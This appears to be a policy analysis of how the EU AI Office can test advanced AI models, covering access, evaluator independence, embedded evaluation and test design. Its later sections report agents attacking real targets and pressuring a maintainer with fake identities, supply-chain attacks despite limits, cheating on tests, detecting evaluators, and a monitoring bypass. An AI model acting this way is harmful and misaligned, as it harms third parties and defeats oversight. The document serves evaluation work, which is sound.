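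The regulation allows "access to model weights" but does not say that the weights must leave the provider's premises. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators could instead work on site or use a special API that lets them study the model's internal workings while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A clean room, an isolated environment where testers analyse sensitive material, would serve a similar purpose.

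If the weights stay with the provider, however, the provider runs the machines and may be able to watch the test or substitute another version of the model. The Office could reduce this risk by inspecting the hosting infrastructure and checking that the files match those in commercial use. Moving the weights would be easier to justify if the provider had already tampered with a test.

### Open-weight models

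If a provider has published a model's weights, the Office can download them like anyone else. It can then inspect the model's internal workings, fine-tune it and test it on its own computers, and the provider will have no logs of the test. To do this, the Office needs enough computing power or the money to rent it.

Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable when users can modify a model themselves, because the test then resembles what users might do. A user of an open-weight model might make a version that doesn't refuse requests, so testing such a version is realistic.

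The Office may still need an access decision for what the provider has not published, such as the training code, an earlier version of the model, or the filters on the provider's own chatbot. If a bank runs the model on its own servers without those filters, testing the chatbot would reveal little about the bank's version.

### Providers outside the EU

Most leading developers keep their models and engineers outside the EU, which makes an access decision harder to enforce. Under Article 92(5), the provider "or its representative" must supply the information requested, and the people legally authorised to represent the company must provide the access. Article 54 of the Act requires most providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission should be able to send its decision to someone in the EU.

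A representative may be of limited help after accepting the decision. A small office in Dublin, for example, can answer letters but probably cannot provide access to servers in California or Shenzhen. Article 92 does not allow Commission officials to enter a data centre and copy a model, inside or outside the EU. The Commission therefore depends on someone at the company to create an account or unlock a machine.

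The Commission's leverage comes from fines and from the provider's wish to keep selling in the EU. A provider would gain little by delaying, because a request for access restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine. This rule is in Article 10 of the implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The period can normally last no more than ten years in total, not counting any time the case spends in court.

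This should be enough to persuade a company with many European customers and assets, but it might not persuade one with few customers and no property in the EU. The Office can still test such a company's model if the company has published the weights. Otherwise, the Office may have to rely on an ordinary customer account, unless the company blocks that too.

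## Who would do the testing, and are there enough of them?

AI Office staff can test a model, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do it. Neither group is large. The Office has reported just over 40 people in its AI safety unit, and many of the most experienced outside testers work, or recently worked, with the companies whose models they would judge. The Office could probably run a few thorough tests a year, but it could not regularly test every advanced model.

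### Four kinds of tester

Under Article 92(2), the European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They have to meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including expertise in AI and independence from AI providers. Article 4 of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows it to find them through an open call, on the panel itself, or under EU procurement rules. With the Office's own staff, that makes four kinds of tester:

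| Tester | How they get the job | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | They already work for the Commission | They know the case, and secrets stay in-house | There are few of them |
| Experts from an open call | The Commission selects them using published criteria | They can bring rare skills, such as virology | A new call takes time |
| Scientific panel members | The Commission appoints them directly | No selection procedure | Most have another job, and the panel has no laboratory |
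| Contractors | They win a contract under procurement rules | They can bring a whole team and its software | They may also work for AI companies |

An "expert" can apparently be an organisation as well as a person, because the regulation's independence criteria include shared ownership and management, which would make little sense for an individual.

The Commission may keep a standing list of people who have answered an open call, and appoint from it without another selection procedure. This could save a lot of time in an emergency, since choosing the scientific panel took the Commission more than eight months.

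The Commission can appoint panel members faster than other outsiders, but a member who had voted for an alert about a model would be testing their own suspicion if appointed to evaluate it. The regulation does not forbid this, but the Commission would do better to choose someone who had not helped write the alert, because the provider could otherwise claim that the tester had made up their mind beforehand.

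### Who counts as independent?

Article 3 of the regulation covers the experts whom the Commission appoints, but not its own staff, who are subject to the general rules for EU officials. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation
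- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission.

"Resources" could include free computing time, which AI companies sometimes give to researchers. The Commission can also look back further than 12 months, since that is only the minimum.

It is less clear why earlier work for the Commission matters. It might count in an expert's favour, because the Commission has already checked their background, or against them, if they worked closely with a provider's staff during a previous test.

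Experts must remain independent throughout their appointment and make the same declaration of interests as panel members. Uuk had criticised the draft for not requiring this declaration. He also wanted the Commission to publish the declarations and to bar experts from working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment. The final text requires neither. An expert could therefore clear a company's model in May and start work there in June, although EU law would still bind them to professional secrecy.

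Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or have access to, adequate information security protocols. Allowing access helps academics, since a professor with an ordinary office computer could still qualify by working on someone else's secure system.

### Objections and dismissal

A provider can send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert appointed to test its model lacks the necessary competence or independence. The Commission may then dismiss the expert only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. It may also dismiss an expert who stops protecting confidential information, or whose changed circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence.

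The high standard of proof makes it harder for a provider to delay a test by objecting to the tester. But the procedure does little to exclude experts who are likely to be too lenient, because the provider has no reason to object to them and the regulation gives competitors, researchers and consumer groups no right to object.

The grounds for dismissal also have a gap. Suppose a newspaper discovers that an expert has owned shares in the provider all along but did not declare them. The expert's circumstances have not changed, and the provider has not complained. The Commission could probably still end the appointment because the expert had misled it, but the regulation should have covered this case expressly.

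### When the best tester is the least eligible

Corvane, the invented company from earlier, has a model that can take over water utilities' software. In this example, the Commission wants outside experts to measure how reliably the model does this, and two teams apply.

One imaginary applicant, Norrvik, is a firm in Umeå with 14 employees. It spent two years testing Corvane's models for hacking ability, under a contract that ended seven months ago and brought in 60% of its revenue. Its engineers know which tools the models handle well and how long they need to work on an attack. The other applicant is a university group in Porto that has never had a contract with an AI company. It has tested only small open-weight models and would need months to build what Norrvik already has.

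The Porto group may find nothing because it failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. If Norrvik reports the same result, people may suspect it of favouring a former customer that could hire it again.

**The case for excluding Norrvik** starts with the AI Act, which requires experts to be independent from AI providers and takes precedence over the implementing regulation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluators are small organisations that depend on the companies they assess. Some of their staff may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. The paper compares this with Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees. It adds that research has found such incentives systematically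 bias financial auditors towards the result management prefers.

Other EU bodies are also stricter about conflicts of interest. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts the use of experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

**The case for accepting Norrvik** relies mainly on the regulation's wording. The Commission must "take into account" an expert's contracts, which is weaker than a ban. Disqualifying experts for any contract would also be hard to apply, because it would exclude nearly everyone who had used a commercial model. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement to see an unreleased model has a contract with the provider, and so does anyone who pays for a chatbot.

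There may also be too few alternatives. Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. Uuk, who otherwise wants tougher rules, therefore proposed a transition period. Until 2 August 2028, the Commission would exclude only people with current ties. After that date, it would automatically exclude any expert who had a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months. Under Uuk's proposal, Norrvik could take the job today, but not in the same circumstances after August 2028. The final regulation has no transition period.

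The strict reading is more convincing for current ties, since an expert must be independent for the whole appointment. The lenient reading is more convincing for past ties, but how large they were should matter. A contract that brought in 60% of a firm's revenue seven months ago is a serious problem, while one that brought in 2% probably isn't.

The Commission may also be able to use Norrvik's knowledge without appointing the firm. It could request Norrvik's old test reports and software from Corvane under Article 91, if Corvane has them, and give the Porto group what it needs to build a better test.

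### How many people does the Office have?

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen gave the figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament, whose question followed news of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They may be well placed to test whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but the Office would probably need outside help to test whether the model could guide someone through growing a dangerous virus.

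These 40 people spend only part of their time testing models. The Office also has to read providers' reports, follow up incidents and analyse the answers to its information requests.

Christoph reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. That would be about four times the size of the current safety unit, although other units also do some of this work. The whole Office already has nearly 160 staff, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

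Further hiring may not help much with testing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the Office planned to hire 53 more people to handle its wider role in enforcing the AI Act and to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new AI products under supervision. Much of that wider role concerns finished AI products rather than the models they are built on.

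The Office has also had less money than its British counterpart. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cited funding of €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the Office, while the UK AI Security Institute had started with £100 million ($135 million). The gap in funding for tests was probably wider, because the institute concentrates on studying and testing advanced models and the Office has many other tasks. At least two people left the Office for the institute that year. The British government had also exempted the institute from much of its usual bureaucracy, which made hiring easier.

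The UK institute, however, has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on developers to cooperate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, also works through agreements with developers. The AI Office has strong powers but comparatively few people to use them.

The Office's safety unit could complete roughly 10 thorough evaluations a year if half its staff did nothing else. This assumes each evaluation takes as much work as Apollo Research's at OpenAI, described below, to which Apollo is sending six people for four months. There may already be tens of models in the systemic-risk class. A narrow test of a single ability would take much less work, but the Office probably can't spare half the unit.

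### Grading the evaluators

Most testing by outsiders is external evaluation, in which the provider chooses and often pays the testers. The AI Office wants to make these testers more reliable. On 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need to understand the risk in question, be skilled at testing models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

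The participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns. They asked for clarifications and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Concerns about these criteria are unsurprising, because a scoring system has to turn cases like Norrvik's into numbers. The Office published its report on the workshop in October and said its views might still change.

The scores would not determine who can test a model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop expressly excluded the independent experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. But it would be strange for the Office to give a firm a low score for independence and then appoint it, so the scores will probably influence appointments too.

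The think tank interface had proposed going further while the Code of Practice was still a draft. Its *Position Statement* recommended that the AI Office accredit and actively supervise outside evaluators. Providers would have had to use one unless a four-week search found nobody qualified. A guaranteed market might encourage new firms to enter the field, but it would not make evaluators less dependent on the companies that pay them.

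### What embedded evaluators can see

External evaluators traditionally receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release and test it from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models internally.

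Embedded evaluation is meant to deal with this. Independent evaluators work inside the company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff at the research organisation GovAI, compares this to the on-site inspections common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

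They describe a first trial from March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting altered the label and let the agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. Someone testing Claude from outside would have had little chance of finding this, because the flaw was in Anthropic's systems, not the model.

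Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine at least three things:

- whether a company notices when its own AI agents cause harm
- whether those agents can get around the restrictions placed on them
- whether models still do what their developers intend, throughout training and use.

The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that merely made the developer look bad. Serious problems would go to the developer's board, and later to a government body if the board failed to deal with them.

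Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove the company's own safety claims. Apollo concentrates on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue its own goals. Testing specific claims makes the results easier to judge, because readers know exactly what the evaluators tested, but it may miss a danger that the company has made no claim about. The broader access that GovAI proposes would help more in finding such dangers.

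The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has published minimum conditions for this kind of work. Evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, according to Tom's Guide (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

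Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. The evaluators' letter opposed this kind of tie. Anthropic is discussing further trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

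| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control, and whether anyone could tell | It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
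| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. They worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, so they know how OpenAI treats outside evaluators, though they are hardly neutral about a company that had just fired them.

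Apollo presents the project as a first step. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers of a reassuring report can then see what Apollo could not check.

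Financial interests can also complicate the choice of an otherwise good evaluator. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a regulator would still want to know whether the two companies might discuss a sale again.

Control over publication has been the most difficult issue. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it would comment on and approve reports from new ones.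 OpenAI said it removed only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

The Commission would not have to accept those cuts. If OpenAI removed the evidence for one of Apollo's findings, the Commission could request it under Article 91, provided it was needed to assess compliance. The Commission could also ask about something an employee had told Apollo but OpenAI had refused to confirm. OpenAI could be fined for a misleading answer, so the Commission's questions would be much harder to avoid than Apollo's.

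The more evaluators the companies invite in under these agreements, the fewer experienced ones the Commission can appoint under Article 92 without an argument about independence. If Apollo's four months at OpenAI began in December 2026, for example, its contract would end in April 2027, and the Commission would have to take that contract into account until at least April 2028. METR, Transluce and Goodfire have similar ties.

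### The Commission's next workshop

On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists many of the questions that companies and evaluators have been negotiating in private. They include how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, on what grounds a provider may remove or delay any of it, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or wait for a period before taking a job in the industry.

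One question is how to judge an evaluator whose best work is confidential. Another is whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade embedded evaluators publicly. Applicants must submit proposals, which the Office will combine into a document for discussion.

The workshop will not create any duties. But if most leading developers start hosting embedded evaluators, the Office might argue that a provider that refuses is no longer using the state-of-the-art methods that Article 55 requires. Providers would probably reply that Article 55 covers tests of a model, not access to their offices and staff.

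### Should the Office test models itself?

The Office could instead supervise tests that others carry out. It would set standards for evaluators, read their full results and check some of them.

The main argument for supervision is that the Office is small and embedded evaluators can see more. Article 92 does not entitle the Commission's testers to attend meetings or work in a company's offices for months, so they might well have missed the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. Supervision also costs the public less, because providers or charities pay for much of the testing. It can continue for as long as a model is in use.

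It could also make different kinds of evaluation easier to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A regulator could match the level of assurance to the risk, as it can with the level of access to a model.

The best argument for direct testing is that the provider does not control it, since the Commission can test a model without an invitation. With external evaluation, a company can choose a lenient tester, leave the most worrying model out of the agreement or stop inviting a tester who finds too much. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided. Companies that invite no testers would escape external evaluation entirely, and they may need it most.

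The Office also needs some testing experience to supervise evaluators well, because someone who has never got a model to carry out a difficult attack will struggle to tell whether an evaluator tried hard enough.

On balance, the Office should leave most routine testing to others and keep a team that can run a few tests of its own, since it can check an evaluator's work without repeating all of it. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused all of 1,000 dangerous requests. If the Office tries 100 new ones and the model answers eight, the Office has learned, at roughly a tenth of the cost, that the first test was too weak or did not cover the right requests.

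The Office should test a model itself when an important safety claim rests on a single evaluator with close ties to the provider, when two evaluators disagree, or when a provider has given no outside evaluator access. Even if contractors do much of the work, the Office's own staff should lead at least some of these tests, because they are less likely than outside firms to need the provider's next contract.

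## How would an evaluation run from start to finish?

A thorough evaluation would probably take several months. The testers would spend most of that time building the tasks and checking the results, and only days or weeks running the model. EU law regulates how the AI Office gets access to a model and which outsiders may test it, but leaves the design of the test almost entirely to the testers.

The nearest real examples come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the hacking ability of several advanced models in 2026. The AI Office could use similar methods to test the model from Corvane, an invented company. That model took over a copy of the software that runs water utilities in nine EU countries.

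### What the law prescribes

| Step | Required by law | Only good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A purpose that fits Article 92 | A precise question and a threat scenario |
| Consultation | Consulting the AI Board | Doing so before requesting access |
| Tasks | Nothing | Realistic tasks of varying difficulty |
| Access | A formal decision with the means, conditions and deadline | Versions with and without safeguards |
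| Elicitation | Nothing | Serious attempts to bring out the model's full ability |
| Containment | No specific rule | No internet access, and live monitoring |
| Number of runs | Nothing | Enough runs to answer the question |
| Scoring | Nothing | Rules fixed in advance, and checks for cheating |
| Comparison | Nothing | Results from people and earlier models |
| Safeguard tests | Nothing | Attempts to get around the public version's protections |
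| Report | No set content or format | Every run, with the uncertainty and the limits |

The order of the steps is less flexible than it looks in the table. The access decision has to be so detailed that the testers must design most of the test before the Commission can adopt the decision.

The rules don't require the model to be contained during a test, which is a notable gap. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols, but these protect the provider's secrets and don't stop a model from attacking other people's computers.

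### The question and the threat scenario

Corvane claims that its model needs an expert's help. The Office could test this by checking whether the model, without safeguards or human help, can take control of a typical water utility's pumps within 48 hours, starting from one office computer.

The details come from a threat scenario, which describes who would attack, where they would start and what harm they could do. In this case, a small criminal gang with no specialists has bought access to an employee's computer.

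Each detail, including the time limit, can change the result. In AISI's newest test, GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to break into a simulated network. A 24-hour limit would have made more than half of its successful attempts fail.

Where the attacker starts is just as important. AISI's tests have mostly assumed that the attacker is already inside the network, so they don't show whether a model could get in. In the newest test, a configuration error also put the models further inside than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test starts both outside and inside the network in the next version. The Office could do the same with Corvane's model if it has time.

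### The tasks

Short tasks take few resources to run and show which skills a model has. AISI has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in a single program. A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish.

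The Last Ones is a 32-step test on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs and getting through 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs in May. However, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them.

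Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial equipment, so it is closer to Corvane's case. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, while the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 runs. The April failure was weak evidence about how well the model could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The Office could avoid this problem by starting some runs right next to the simulated pumps.

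On 1 December, AISI published its hardest test so far, a range called Zero Energy. It simulates a research company with much better security than the one in The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a route for the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Mathur.

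Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits to the result. The models' safeguards were off, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

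Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. If the Office started building a range for Corvane today, the range might be too easy by the time it was ready. The Office would do better to include tasks it expects the model to fail, because if the model solves everything, the Office can't tell where its ability ends. The security company Irregular, for example, has a set of tasks involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better than the comparison model on most levels, but that neither solved a task at the top level.

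The Office could start with Inspect, the testing software that AISI has published for anyone to use. The two researchers who warned about Corvane could also share their copy of the utilities' software. The Office should alter the copy before using it, since Corvane may have trained its model on the researchers' paper.

### Access

The Corvane test needs the model both with and without its safeguards, but probably not the weights.

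The Commission should also specify how fast the model has to work. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes) in 15.4 hours. If the Office ran 50 copies of a similar model at once, it would need almost 240 million tokens an hour.

### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers try different instructions, give the model better tools and allow it more computing time. Without elicitation, a failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly.

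Computing time alone can change the result. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short tasks so that it can compare results over several years. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks with this limit, and always solved all six without it. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

A strict token limit therefore suits comparing models, but the Office wants to know what Corvane's model can do for a determined gang. The Office should raise the limit until more tokens stop improving the model's results, or until an attack would cost more than the gang could plausibly spend.

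The testers should try different combinations of tools and instructions on practice tasks, choose the best one, and then use it unchanged on fresh tasks. If they kept adjusting the setup during the final runs, they couldn't tell how much of the success was due to the model rather than their own help. They should also ask Corvane which tools its own engineers use, because the company has had much longer to learn how to get the best results from its model.

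Even good elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the December results.

### Keeping the test contained

A model that is good enough at hacking to be worth testing may also attack real targets during the test. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking task 122 times with seven models and gave them live internet access. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

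AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents did not break out of their test environment, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face the same month. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which systems the agents could attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means.

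AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing strange data traffic. But the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents' work as it happened, so the quick shutdown was much less useful.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, which is too often for a tester to reasonably ignore.

AISI has since changed its methods. It ran the December test without internet access and monitored the models separately to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

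The Office should do the same with Corvane's model. It should also:

- install all the necessary tools in advance
- check that a person can solve each task by permitted means
- state plainly which systems the model may attack
- have someone on duty who can stop every run at once
- prevent the copies of the model from communicating with each other.

Working offline makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a criminal's model could look things up online. This loss of realism is acceptable, especially since both Astra models broke into Zero Energy offline. If a test in Brussels damaged a real water company, the Office would also lose much of its authority to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents.

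Containment also protects the test from models that probe their surroundings. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff. Corvane's model might similarly detect that it is working for a regulator.

### Would it attack without being asked?

The July incident raised the separate question of whether a model would attack systems outside its task. AISI tested this in September with a much safer method. Another AI model simulated the internet and told the tested model the results of its actions, so nothing the tested model did could affect a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the filters against hacking were off because AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt if nothing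 stopped it.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though the UK AISI gave it fewer tests. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), Astra often asked for permission first. The same automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission.

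AISI then reran the 10 scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, stating more clearly that anything not listed was off limits. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The clearer instructions almost certainly helped, because such a large drop would very rarely happen by chance. But a model that ignores a plain limit in 8% of runs would still be dangerous in a test with internet access.

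The main limitation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

The Office could run a similar test on Corvane's model and report the results separately. A model that is able to attack a water utility might never do so unless asked, and a less capable model might be more likely to attempt an attack unasked.

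### How many runs?

A model can succeed at a task in the morning and fail at it in the afternoon, so one run isn't enough. But a few runs often show less than people assume. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the ranges for AISI's tests are:

| Model and range | Successful runs | Plausible true success rate |
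|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The two results for Mythos Preview overlap too much to prove that the newer version is better. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each run, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about one in four such comparisons. AISI would have needed around 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. However, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is another sign of progress.

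Showing that something is rare takes many more runs. If a model never succeeds in 300 independent runs, its true success rate is probably no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this limit.

Even a 1% success rate for an attack may be too high, because a gang that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Long runs make this kind of certainty expensive. The following estimates use the median time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in December, which were 15.4 hours and $168:

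| Runs without a success | True rate could still be about | Computing cost | Time if one run follows another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,700 | 6 days |
| 30 | 10% | $5,000 | 19 days |
| 100 | 3% | $17,000 | 64 days |
| 300 | 1% | $50,000 | 193 days |

Running the older GPT-6 Astra 300 times would cost about $129,000 and take almost a year and a half. Failed runs may cost more than these estimates, because a model that doesn't succeed can continue until it reaches its limit.

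The computing cost is modest for a regulator, and doing 50 runs in parallel would cut the running time from 193 days to about four. Staff time is likely to be a bigger constraint because the Office's safety unit is small. If a reviewer needs half a day to check the results of each run, 300 runs would take 150 working days to review.

The Office can save effort by matching the number of runs to the claim it wants to support. One verified success without an expert's help would be enough to contradict Corvane. Thirty runs would give a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds. The Office would need hundreds of runs only to support a claim that success is very rare.

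AISI has published a tool, optstop, that ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough. The testers should choose the stopping rule before they start. Otherwise, they might be tempted to stop as soon as they like the result.

These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. In July, one of AISI's agents left public messages for other agents working on the same task. Later agents found and used these messages, so their runs were not independent.

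More runs on the same network do not show how a model would do on a different one. For Corvane, 10 runs on each of three differently built utilities would be more informative than 30 runs on one.

### Scoring

The simplest score is whether the model reached its goal. In the Corvane test, a computer could check whether the model had changed the speed of a simulated pump. The testers could also count how many steps the model completed, because a model that always fails at the last step is much more worrying than one that fails at the first.

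Automatic scoring can be wrong if a model cheats, for example by finding the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove. According to The Decoder, all five models that AISI examined tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI therefore has people review the records before it publishes results on what a model can do.

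The testers need to define cheating before they start, because unusual solutions can be legitimate. If Corvane's model guesses a pump operator's password, it has probably done what a real attacker would do. If it reads the password in the testers' notes, the run shouldn't count as a success, but the report should still mention what happened.

They should also decide in advance what to do with interrupted runs. AISI left out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem had cut short, which was reasonable because the model had not caused the problem. Counting it as a failure would have changed the result only from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12. If a result were closer, a provider might accuse the Office of leaving out runs that didn't suit it.

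### Comparison with people and earlier models

A success rate of 30% is hard to interpret without a comparison, and AISI often uses the time a human expert would need. It estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that could take an expert about 12 hours.

Some of these human times are rough because AISI has timed experts on a little over a third of its short tasks and relies on estimates for the others. It has few measured times for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

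The gang in the threat scenario has no experts, so the Office should also ask a few people with ordinary computer skills to attack the simulated utility without the model. The model would add little to the danger if they often succeeded using free tools, but a success by the model would be much more significant if they never got past the first step. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

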